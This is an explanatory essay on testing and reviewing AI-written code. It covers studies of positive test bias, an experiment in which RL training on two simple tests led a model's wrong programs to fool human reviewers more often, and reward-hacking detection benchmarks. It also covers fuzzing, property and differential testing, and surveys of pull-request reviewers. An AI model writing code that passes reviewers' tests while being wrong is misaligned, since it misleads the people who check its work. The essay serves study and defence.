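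Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found positive test bias in every condition they tried. In some cases it was stronger when the program contained errors. They also had testers think aloud, and concluded that the specification drives testers' ideas about what to check. In a review from a 1993 conference, *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, Leventhal and colleagues reported about four confirming tests for every test that challenges the program. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one to test against, and still showed the bias.

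That last finding matters for model-written code because the only specification is often a request of one or two sentences. A reviewer who tests only what the request mentions will check the same few behaviours that the model wrote the code to produce.

Confirming tests aren't foolish. A program that fails on ordinary inputs is useless, and one quick run can show this.

Adding more testers doesn't necessarily make up for the bias. *How do students test software units?* (2021) describes an earlier study in which researchers pooled the tests of all the students on an assignment and ran them on every student's program. The students' tests detected only 13.6% of the bugs, because almost all of them covered only the "happy path", the case in which nothing unusual happens. In Juristo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each fault was found by at least some students, but those students had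 learnt techniques for choosing inputs.

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier research, cites two studies that link confirmation bias in testing to more defects in released software.

Reviewers are often in a hurry too. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people testing by hand found fewer defects under time pressure, but more per hour (p < .001 for both). So two hurried testers might find more than one who takes twice as long, provided they don't both try the same inputs. In another experiment, time pressure had no measurable effect on the quality of the test cases people designed (p = .92).

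### Training a model on the two simplest tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when training rewards a model for passing the kind of tests that people write. The model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, is far weaker than those developers use today, but the experiment is still one of the most direct studies of this problem.

The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, reviewers often judged programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complex values such as very large numbers. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute based on how these reviewers tested programs.

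They first trained the model to imitate reference solutions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving each program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the initial model passed.

To compare the two models, the researchers hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and asked each of them to judge ten practice programs. They dismissed those who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers, and kept the other ten people. These reviewers were experienced in Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions.

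The reviewers judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes for each program, could write their own tests and run the code, and didn't know which model had written it. No reviewer saw the same problem twice. Reviewers chose one of five confidence levels from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

| | Initial model | After training on two tests |
|---|---|---|
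| Programs that reviewers misjudged | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that reviewers approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

After the model was trained to pass simple tests, the share of its programs that reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. The reviewers' error rate was not much lower than the 50% expected from random guessing.

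The figures also imply that nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. Each additional approval adds an error if the program is wrong and removes one if it is correct, and the error rate rose by 14.4 points, almost exactly as much as the approval rate.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate using only problems that both models had got wrong, so the increase can't be due to the trained model failing on different problems from the initial one.

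Reviewers put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the initial model's. They spent slightly more time on them and wrote slightly more tests, which also differed more from one another. But on the initial model's programs they were already using 90% of the ten minutes allowed, so they couldn't have spent much longer.

### Code that was harder to read and passed the tests

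One reviewer wrote four tests for a program by the trained model, saw it pass all of them, and was 100% confident that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The initial model's program for the same problem was worse, but it failed the first test a reviewer wrote, so it was less misleading.

On another problem, the initial model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%, but the reviewer accepted only the trained model's program. The initial model's program had a clear structure, and the reviewer noticed without running it that it didn't handle one condition. The trained model's program was hard to follow, so the reviewer wrote three tests instead, and all three passed.

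Wen and colleagues think this was common. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time) and more branching. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the training had selected for programs that pass such tests.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. In the cinema queue exercise, the initial model's program accessed the entries for the two previous people in the queue without checking that there were two, and reviewers easily spotted this. The trained model's program did not have this error. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that a reviewer wrote.

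A reviewer might reasonably reject a program because they can't read it. In the experiment, that would have been the wrong answer whenever the program worked. On a real project, it is normal to ask for clearer code, because other people will have to maintain it.

### Reviewers who misjudged the same programs

To check that their reward resembled human judgement, Wen and colleagues calculated how closely different verdicts agreed:

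| Verdicts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | .63 |
| A reviewer and the two simplest tests | .59 |
| A reviewer and the full set of tests | .49 |

The full set of tests determined which programs counted as correct, so the last row shows how well reviewers recognised correct programs. The other rows show how independent their judgements were, though the researchers didn't use those rows for this purpose.

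If two reviewers had agreed only because each one's judgments correlated .49 with correctness, the correlation between them would have been about .24 (.49 × .49). It was .63, which means they often misjudged the same programs. The two simplest tests also shared errors with the reviewers. Their correlation with a reviewer was .59, and it could have been at most .49 if correctness were all they had in common.

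This calculation assumes that all three figures describe the same set of programs. If they do, the reviewers and the simple tests missed some of the same wrong programs, and a second reviewer working in the same way would have caught fewer of the remaining wrong programs than the average error rate suggests.

### Did the model learn to mislead people?

The training may have changed which wrong programs the reviewers saw, while the reviewers judged each kind of program as well as before. This explanation is simpler than the one in the experiment's title.

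Suppose reviewers approve 60% of wrong programs that pass the two simplest tests, and 10% of wrong programs that fail at least one. (These percentages, and the 40 and 76 below, are invented to match the experiment's results.)

| Out of 100 wrong programs | Pass both tests | Fail at least one | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 60 | 24 + 6 = 30 |
| After training | 76 | 24 | 46 + 2 = 48 |

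The false approval rate rises from 30% to 48% even though the reviewers are no worse at judging either kind of program. To show that the trained model's code was also more deceptive, a study would have to find that, among wrong programs that pass both tests, reviewers approve a larger share after the training than before it.

The damage to someone relying on the review is the same under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If the simple explanation is right, better tests would solve most of the problem. If the model also writes more confusing code, reviewers would have to insist on readable code too.

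The design also limits what we can conclude about ordinary training. Wen and colleagues deliberately built the reward to resemble reviewers' tests, so they measured how much harm a close resemblance can do, not how close the resemblance usually is. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's ratings, so it could easily have the same weakness. The situation is different for a company that trains a model on large test suites.

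Wen and colleagues tested this by training a model with a reward for passing every test in the benchmark and comparing the results on 160 of the 250 problems. This model did get better at writing correct programs, and the false approval rate rose much less than with the two-test reward. Reviewers' confidence in its programs also better matched whether they were correct.

A plausible reason is that this reward is zero for a program that passes only the simple tests, so training doesn't reinforce that program more than any other wrong one. The benefit might be smaller if the reward were the fraction of tests passed, because a program that handled only the ordinary cases would then get some reward. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, some training projects still use a fractional reward.

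With only ten reviewers, the statistical evidence is modest. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the training made no difference. A test that also uses the size of each change gave p = .049, just under the usual threshold of .05. Both calculations account for differences between reviewers, but not for how much the result would vary if the researchers trained another model in the same way.

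The experiment had no group that only read the code, so we can't tell whether running it helped or hindered these reviewers. Without their tests, they might have approved even more wrong programs, or they might have studied the code more carefully and rejected whatever they didn't understand.

The payments may have encouraged guessing. Reviewers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for an incorrect one, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A reviewer who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct could expect $5.80 for declaring it certainly correct. The payments were the same for both models, so they can't by themselves explain the difference, but they would matter more for programs that left reviewers unsure.

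### A problem with the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found a different possible reason for the unreadable programs. The training software cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This affected roughly 30% to 35% of the problems, so the model sometimes had to write a program without seeing the whole task. The software also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense code.

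The trained model may have written obscure programs because its programs had to be short, not because obscurity fooled anyone. The reward depended only on whether a program passed the two tests, so it couldn't have favored obscurity directly.

The criticism is stronger for the other half of Wen and colleagues' paper, in which people judged a model's answers to questions about long stories. The software shortened the stories so much that 86–88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model didn't receive the stories. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw its rewards rise while its performance got worse.

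They did not repeat the training for the programming task or run a new experiment with human reviewers. They also said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off explained most of the effect on programming. Wen and colleagues replied that they had intended the rewards to be flawed, and that limited information is realistic. But companies would normally try to show a model the whole task, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what ordinary training does.

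The programming result still supports the narrower conclusion that reviewers approved many more wrong programs from a model trained on tests like their own, and that extra effort didn't prevent this. It remains unclear how much of the increase came from the tests and how much from the unreadable code.

### Weak tests without learned exploitation

A July 2026 experiment suggests that training on a few weak tests doesn't always make the problem worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained the same small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) with two different rewards. One used a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

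After 400 training steps, the three-test reward made a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on new tasks, and the experiment ruled out a disadvantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The main model should have done noticeably worse on these tasks if it had learned to exploit weak tests.

The weak tests rewarded wrong programs, but the share of these programs didn't grow during training, and models without this training made the same mistakes. The best explanation is that training rewarded errors the models would have made anyway.

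This result differs from Wen and colleagues', possibly because they used a larger model and harder problems, and rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests to pass. The 2026 experiment also didn't measure how often reviewers approve the resulting programs.

Avoiding models trained on weak tests would not solve the problem for a reviewer, because models without that training make the same mistakes.

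Other recent studies of human review focus more on cheating than on honest mistakes. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers examined synthetic records of coding agents' work and judged whether each was realistic and contained reward hacking. They accepted about 81% of the records, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.82), but rejected more in categories that require subjective judgement. The engineers knew what they were looking for, so the study provides little evidence of how many wrong programs they would approve in an ordinary review.

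A program that fails on the queue 25, 50, 50 contains no sign of cheating. It looks like an honest attempt, which is how *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes the wrong programs its weak tests accepted.

### When a reviewer's tests are independent of the training

New tests written by reviewers are not necessarily independent of the tests used in training. The model in Wen and colleagues' experiment never saw the reviewers' tests during training, yet its wrong programs often passed them because the reviewers' inputs resembled those in the training tests.

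Hidden tests can also misclassify solutions. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, checks solutions against tests that the agent can't see, and its researchers reviewed every solution that an AI judge or another automated check had flagged. The researchers found that some solutions passed the hidden tests without solving the problem, while some that they judged legitimate failed a single hidden test. The hidden tests were useful evidence, but people still had to look at the code.

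The value of a passing test depends on how many wrong programs would also pass it. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 programs, half of them correct, and runs tests that every correct program passes. In the first two rows, 40% and 76% of the wrong programs also pass, the invented shares from the earlier example. In the third row, the tests cover unusual inputs and only 10% of the wrong programs pass, a share that is also invented.

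| Reviewer's tests | Wrong programs that pass | Share of passing programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests, model not trained on similar ones | 20 of 50 | 50 of 70, or 71% |
| Ordinary tests, model trained on similar ones | 38 of 50 | 50 of 88, or 57% |
| Tests of unusual inputs, same trained model | 5 of 50 | 50 of 55, or 91% |

The reviewer does the same work in the second row as in the first but learns much less. If an automated verifier has already run equivalent tests and removed the programs that failed, the reviewer learns nothing by repeating the tests. All 88 remaining programs pass, and 57% of them are correct, as before.

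If the reviewer has worked out the expected output correctly, one failing test is enough to reject the program, however the model was trained. Training on similar tests only makes such failures rarer.

Reviewers' tests are most likely to be independent of the training tests if their inputs come from something the training tests didn't cover. A cashier might think of the queue 25, 50, 50 because running out of small bills is a familiar problem. A developer might remember a customer with no surname or an order cancelled twice. Asking how the program could fail also helps, and a machine can generate inputs that no person would have picked.

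Reviewers rarely know which tests a company used in training, so they can't check whether their own tests overlap with them. They also can't assume that the training tests were thorough. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Rajan audited two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, and found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A cautious reviewer should assume that the code has already passed the first few tests that come to mind, and spend the time on less obvious ones.

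## What do fuzzing, properties and differential testing add to a reviewer's own tests?

A computer can try thousands of inputs in the time a reviewer takes to think of three, without a person's bias toward round numbers. Judging all the outputs by hand would take too long, so the three techniques automate most of the judging. Fuzzing looks for crashes, property-based testing checks outputs against a rule, and differential testing compares them with another program's outputs.

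### Three cheaper oracles

A typical fuzzer works in four steps:

1. Someone writes a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test.
2. The fuzzer takes an example input, called a seed, and changes it at random.
3. It runs the code on the changed input. Many fuzzers, including the widely used AFL, also record which parts of the code ran. They keep any input that reached a new part and change it further.
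4. It saves every input that makes the program crash or hang.

Crashes are a convenient oracle because a fuzzer can recognise one without knowing what the program is for. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) analysed 23,907 bugs that fuzzers had found in 316 open-source projects over more than four years. But a fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss a bug that makes a program return a wrong number and exit normally. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs were among the most frequently reported. Code with a functional bug often finishes without crashing.

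In property-based testing, a person writes a property and a generator that produces random inputs of the right kind. The tool checks the property on hundreds or thousands of these inputs. If one breaks the property, the tool can "shrink" it by looking for a smaller input that also breaks the property. For the faulty bill-splitting function, the tool might first find a failure with 48,317 cents split among 5 people and end up reporting 1 cent split among 2.

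Consider a function that splits 100 cents among three people. A split of 100, 0, 0 satisfies the rule that the shares must add up to the total. It breaks a second rule, that no two shares may differ by more than one cent, but 33, 33, 33 satisfies that one. Only fair splits satisfy both rules, provided the function returns one share per person. Few programs have rules that determine the answer so completely.

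In differential testing, a person examines only the inputs on which two programs' outputs differ. The second program can be an older version, a slow but simple one, or another model's attempt. APEL, for example, searched random databases for ones on which candidate queries gave different results.

### How many random inputs are enough?

Suppose a fault shows on a share p of the inputs that a generator produces. One random input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one reveals it is therefore:

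1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the generator for the bill function picks the total and the number of people, from 2 to 5, uniformly at random. A test misses the fault when the bill divides evenly, which happens with probability 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 or 1/5, depending on the number of people. The average is 0.32, so five random tests all miss the fault with probability 0.32^5, or about 0.003. A reviewer who picks bills that divide evenly, like 100 among 4 or 1,000 among 5, can write a hundred tests without finding the fault.

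The formula also applies to the 1980s text formatter that ignored lines beginning with z. If a generator starts each line with a random lowercase letter, 100 lines have a 98% chance of including at least one that begins with z. The tester would still need a rule such as "every word in the input appears in the output" to notice the missing line.

Random inputs are much less useful against rare failures:

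| The fault shows on | Chance that 100 inputs reveal it | Chance that 10,000 inputs reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 input in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 input in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

Testing 10,000 random inputs has about a 99% chance of missing a fault that occurs on one input in a million. If an automated verifier has already tried 10,000 inputs from the same generator, most of the remaining faults are of this rare kind, and another 10,000 inputs will reveal few of them.

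By the same formula, if the failure rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs would be about 5%. After n runs without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 runs, that limit is 3 in 10,000, so a company that splits a million bills a day could still get up to 300 of them wrong.

This bound holds only for inputs like those the generator produces. Suppose a generator picks each person's share at random and multiplies it by the number of people to get the total. Every total then divides evenly, so the faulty function passes all 10,000 tests. This design is tempting because the right answer is known in advance, and a model that left the remainder out of the function could easily write this generator too.

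The formula doesn't strictly apply to fuzzers like AFL, because each new input depends on earlier ones. Their results also vary a lot from run to run. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), one run of AFL on a program found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, and one run of a modified version, AFLFast, found around 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast, so comparing only the two single runs would have favoured the wrong fuzzer. On another program, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours but 39 after 24. A reviewer therefore learns little from one short fuzzing run that finds no crashes.

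Adding a second fuzzer may not help much. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) found that 13 fuzzers discovered very similar sets of bugs, while static analysers, which don't run the code, found almost entirely different ones. The kind of method seems to matter more than the number of tools for finding different bugs.

### More code covered, but no more faults found

Generated inputs help a reviewer only if someone recognises the wrong outputs. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 97 people, most of them students. Participants had the documentation and one hour to test each Java class, which contained five inserted faults. Some wrote all their tests by hand, and others started from tests generated by EvoSuite, a tool that looks for inputs that reach as many branches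 of the code as possible.

EvoSuite has no specification, so it runs the code and records the result as the expected output. For the faulty bill function, it would write a test that expects 33, 33, 33. Participants had to find and correct such tests.

The table gives averages from the second experiment, in which 48 students each tested one class with EvoSuite and another without it.

| Class | Branches covered with EvoSuite | Branches covered by hand | Faults found with EvoSuite (of 5) | Faults found by hand (of 5) |
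|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line options | 82% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Fractions | 83% | 82% | 1.92 | 1.17 |
| XML document types | 81% | 27% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| List of whole numbers | 79% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.08 |

None of the differences in faults found was statistically significant. With about 12 people per cell, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but on two of the classes, people using EvoSuite covered three or four times as many branches as people without it and found slightly fewer faults.

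In the first experiment, EvoSuite's tests for the command-line class had inputs that could have exposed 3.0 faults on average if people had corrected the expected outputs. The people who received those tests found only 0.38 on average. Like the 1980s testers who overlooked failures on the screen, they missed faults that the test results could have shown them.

Checking the tests was also slow. People who tested the fractions class in the first experiment spent roughly three minutes on each generated test before they began making substantial changes to the tests. Some tests for other classes used random text such as "MGRFCXLD" where a person would have chosen a meaningful name, which made it harder to tell what the output should be.

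The first experiment suggests that people also hold on to bad tests. Because of a configuration problem, EvoSuite produced many tests for the XML class that expected an error about a missing component. The error did not occur when participants ran the code. None of them pointed out the problem. They deleted some of the tests but were unwilling to discard the whole set.

AI models can write more readable tests than EvoSuite did, which should make checking faster. But if the expected outputs come from running the code, somebody still has to spot the wrong ones.

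### Tools that point to suspicious outputs

People test programs better when the tool identifies failures itself. Davis, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested NaNofuzz, a tool that generates inputs for a function and displays the most suspicious results first. It looks for errors, runs that don't finish, and outputs such as NaN ("not a number"), which often results from an invalid calculation. Twenty-eight professional software engineers tested six short programs, using NaNofuzz for some and writing tests by hand for others.

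With NaNofuzz, participants identified bugs 30% more accurately, finished 30% faster and were 20% more confident in their tests. All three differences were significant. But every bug in the experiment caused one of the symptoms that NaNofuzz checks for, and participants were instructed to look for exactly those symptoms, so nobody had to work out the right answer. NaNofuzz would list a wrong result such as 33, 33, 33 among the passed tests.

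A later tool, TerzoN, adds properties and lets people judge individual outputs. In *TerzoN*, Davis, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared it with fast-check, a popular property-based testing tool, in a trial with 14 professionals. The participants exposed 72% more bugs with TerzoN, accurately described more than twice as many, and worked 16% faster. This is encouraging evidence that a better interface can help people use several oracles together, but the trial was small and run by the tool's own developers.

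Traditional fuzzers can be hard to set up. Plöger, Meier and Smith (2021) found that 32 master's students and six security competition players had severe problems getting the fuzzer libFuzzer to run, while most could run a static analyser. In Plöger, Meier and Smith (2023), 47 computer science students worked with AFL and libFuzzer for up to 20 hours each, and only 17 finished all the tasks. A coding agent could probably do much of this set-up today. But by writing the harness, the agent would also determine which parts of the code the fuzzer reaches, so a reviewer who wants an independent check should look at the harness.

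### Finding a rule worth checking

*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews with developers at Jane Street, a financial company that uses property-based testing heavily. In ten interviews, developers said property-based testing had found bugs that their other methods missed. This is decent evidence that the method adds something to hand-written tests, though it relies on the memories of developers who nearly all liked the method.

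Writing the properties was a common obstacle, and in 16 interviews developers said that it slowed them down. One explained that he could glance at an example and judge whether the output was okay, but found it very difficult to turn that judgement into a formal rule. Developers therefore tended to use the method where a rule was easy to find:

| Kind of rule | Interviews that mentioned it | Example |
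|---|---|---|
| The output matches that of a reference program | 17 | A fast sorting function gives the same result as a slow, simple one. |
| One function undoes another | 11 | Saving a document and reopening it gives back the same document. |
| The program doesn't fail catastrophically | 7 | No input causes an unexpected error. |

The most common kind was differential testing, with a program in place of a written rule. The last is the fuzzer's oracle.

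Properties are also short, which helps a reviewer. Developers in 18 interviews mentioned their value in code review. One dreaded reading 10,000 lines of tests and said that a brief property gave him much more confidence in the code. A reviewer of model-written code could read "the shares add up to the total" and decide whether that is what the program should do, without first checking 200 expected outputs.

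Property-based tests can pass even when the code has a bug. One developer recalled a bug in published code that his tests had missed because the generator never produced the relevant case. In 11 interviews, developers admitted that they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Some stopped after a property had caught a couple of bugs.

Other developers checked their tests by looking at examples of the generated inputs (described in eight interviews) or by adding bugs to the code on purpose to see whether the tests caught them (seven interviews). A reviewer could add a bug to a correct bill-splitting function by deleting the step that hands out leftover cents. If the generator produces only totals that divide evenly, all the tests will still pass, and the reviewer will know that the generator is at fault.

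### Properties written by a model

Language models can help with both obstacles. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) describes giving models a library's documentation and prompting them to write both the generators and the properties. In one example, the model wrote a generator for random inputs and several meaningful checks on the output, although the researchers did not consider the test perfect.

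A rule that a model derives from the code is more likely to repeat the code's mistakes than one derived from documentation written before the code. A rule from that documentation can contradict the code, which gives the reviewer a reason to investigate. The difference may be small if the same model wrote both the documentation and the code.

The reviewer would then approve a rule and a generator. Approving a rule is less work than approving many outputs, but people may approve a plausible rule as easily as a plausible output. A reviewer can quickly test a rule by inventing a wrong answer, such as one person paying the whole bill, and checking whether the rule rejects it.

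### Patches that passed the tests but behaved differently

Differential testing has also shown how much an automated verifier can miss. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 patches (small sets of changes) from three AI tools. All the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real past bugs. The researchers first ran the projects' other tests, which the benchmark leaves out, and 7.8% of the patches failed at least one.

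They then compared each patch with the fix that the project's own developers had written. Their method, PatchDiff, works as follows:

1. It runs the existing tests on both versions to find functions that lead to the changed code.
2. It shows OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes on one version and fails on the other.
3. If the test doesn't work, it asks the model to repair it, up to twice.
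4. It runs each remaining test 20 times on both versions. It keeps a test only if it always passes on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these by hand, using the bug description, the developers' fix and the test results.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 |
| Certainly correct | 4 |
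| Impossible to decide | 51 |

Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The true share could well be higher, because they counted none of the undecided patches as wrong and PatchDiff will have missed some differences.

One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that had a check against points with imaginary coordinates. When a certain setting was off, the check also rejected ordinary points. The AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off. Ordinary points then worked and the patch passed the benchmark's tests, but the library also accepted imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with imaginary coordinates, which the developers' version rejected and the AI tool's version accepted. To find this error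 by reading the code, the researchers had to look up the definitions of two other functions.

The 51 undecided cases show why a difference in behavior between two patches does not by itself prove that one is wrong. In one case, the bug report described an error when saving a chart. Both patches fixed the error, but only one kept a certain part of the chart available after someone reopened it, and the report didn't mention whether it should be. Someone who knew what the project's users needed would have had to decide, because better test inputs could not have settled the question.

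Reviewers of a new change have no official fix to compare it with, but they have the old version of the program. In 11 of the 22 wrong patches, the AI tool fixed the reported bug but broke something that had worked before, and comparing the old and new versions can reveal that kind of mistake. In the mathematics library, the old version rejected both ordinary points and imaginary coordinates, and the new one accepted both. The reviewer would see both differences and have to recognise that only the change for ordinary points was intended.

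### When two programs agree and both are wrong

A reviewer can also ask a second model to write the same program and compare the two. Suppose two models each attempt the same 100 tasks and get 20 wrong, and that they make the same mistake whenever both fail a task. The more often they fail the same tasks, the fewer failures a comparison can reveal. In the second column of this invented example, the models share 16 of their 20 failures.

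| | Failures are independent | Failures mostly coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs right | 64 | 76 |
| Only one program wrong | 32 | 8 |
| Both programs wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Share of matching pairs that are wrong | 4 of 68, or 6% | 16 of 92, or 17% |

Each model's programs were wrong 20% of the time. When the two programs agree, the chance of a mistake falls to 6% if the models' failures are independent, but only to 17% if they mostly coincide. In the second case, a reviewer who treats agreement as confirmation will approve 16 faulty programs for every 100 pairs compared.

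We can expect two models to share some bugs. Gao and colleagues point out that most models learn from public code, which is known to contain bugs, so two models may have learnt the same bad habit from the same examples. They may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. For example, both may overlook leftover cents when asked to "split the bill equally", because the request doesn't mention them. Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers in which omitted edge cases were among the bugs that were hard to diagnose.

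Gao and colleagues report that different models tend to produce different kinds of bugs. That is a reason to use a model from another family for differential testing instead of asking the first model again, but it doesn't show how often the two models will fail on the same task.

In differential testing, it may be better to compare the model's code with a program that no model wrote, even if that program is slow or covers only part of the task. For example, a restaurant that has split bills in a spreadsheet for years has probably already had to decide who pays the extra cent when a bill doesn't divide evenly.

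## What evidence do reviewers of AI pull requests rely on, and who produced it?

Reviewers of a pull request, or proposed set of edits, see a diff, the author's description and the results of the project's automatic checks. They can comment, ask for changes or merge the edits into the project. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub popularised this way of working after its launch in 2008. Popular projects soon had dozens of open requests, and teams increasingly required the build and the tests to pass before a person looked at a change.

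An agent that writes a change often writes the new tests and the description too, so much of the evidence the reviewer sees comes from the same model as the code. Human authors also test their own work, and their tests have blind spots too, but a reviewer can ask them why a test checks for a certain result, and they may know something about the project that isn't in the code.

### How many agent-written changes does a person check?

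In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked pull requests in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the share for human-written requests, which stayed at about 14%.

The fall is encouraging, but many of these reviews are not very independent. For 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if we count that developer as an independent reviewer, but less often if we count them as the author. Counting them as the author makes more sense here, because a developer who forgot to mention a requirement to the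 agent may well forget it again when reading the result.

Researchers also disagree about how reviewers' strictness changes over time. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers became less strict, approving more agent-written pull requests and commenting on fewer.

GitHub has no record of a reviewer running a change on their own computer unless the reviewer mentions it there, so researchers have to ask reviewers how often they run the code.

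### What reviewers say would convince them

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. All of them answered matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests.

| Reviewers who said they... | Human-authored | AI-authored |
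|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic themselves to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval if they can't verify some part in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

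Reviewers say they use tests more on AI-authored code but are less willing to approve the code based on tests. This is reasonable, since a test can help someone investigate a change without being enough to justify merging it. Among 158 people who explained why AI-authored requests were harder to approve, 25 mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

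Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each. By average rank, running the code locally came seventh for human-authored pull requests and fifth for AI-authored ones, still behind reasoning about the logic, checking tests, looking at the surrounding code and working out what the change is for. Weighing up design and maintainability ranked fifth for human-authored pull requests and sixth for AI-authored ones. These ranks are relative, so they don't show how often or for how long people run the code.

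The survey also doesn't separate reviewers who rerun the agent's tests from those who write their own, since both would choose "run or inspect tests". That difference matters more to the independence of the evidence than the rise from 52% to 65% does.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report further answers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, apparently from the same survey, as the samples are identical. The researchers asked whether people would accept a change without further explanation if it passed all the automatic checks.

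| Type of change | Likely to accept if human-authored | Likely to accept if AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest gap was for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. A test suite can check that behaviour is unchanged only where it covers that behaviour, so the caution seems justified. Comparing the old and new versions' outputs, much as PatchDiff compared two fixes, would be a more direct check. Part of the gap may come from the survey's design, because the question about AI-authored code came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. Rahman and colleagues treat the differences as upper bounds.

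Of 200 substantive answers about how people's review habits had changed, 125 mentioned more active checking, such as running changes locally or reading the generated tests closely. One reviewer had stopped skimming new tests because AI often "tests tautologies", meaning it checks things that could hardly fail. Another 18 answers mentioned using AI tools to help review, which saves time but may bring back the blind spots the reviewer is trying to avoid.

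When asked which information would help them most in reviewing AI pull requests, 35.6% of reviewers chose a summary of which parts AI had generated and which parts a person had edited by hand, compared with 11.7% for human-authored pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing AI pull requests for 29.3%, compared with 14.6% for human-authored ones.

These accounts are self-reported, and reviewers may be less careful in practice. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions. A reviewer who distrusts AI-written code can still approve a faulty change that is hard to follow.

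### Researchers who check code alone

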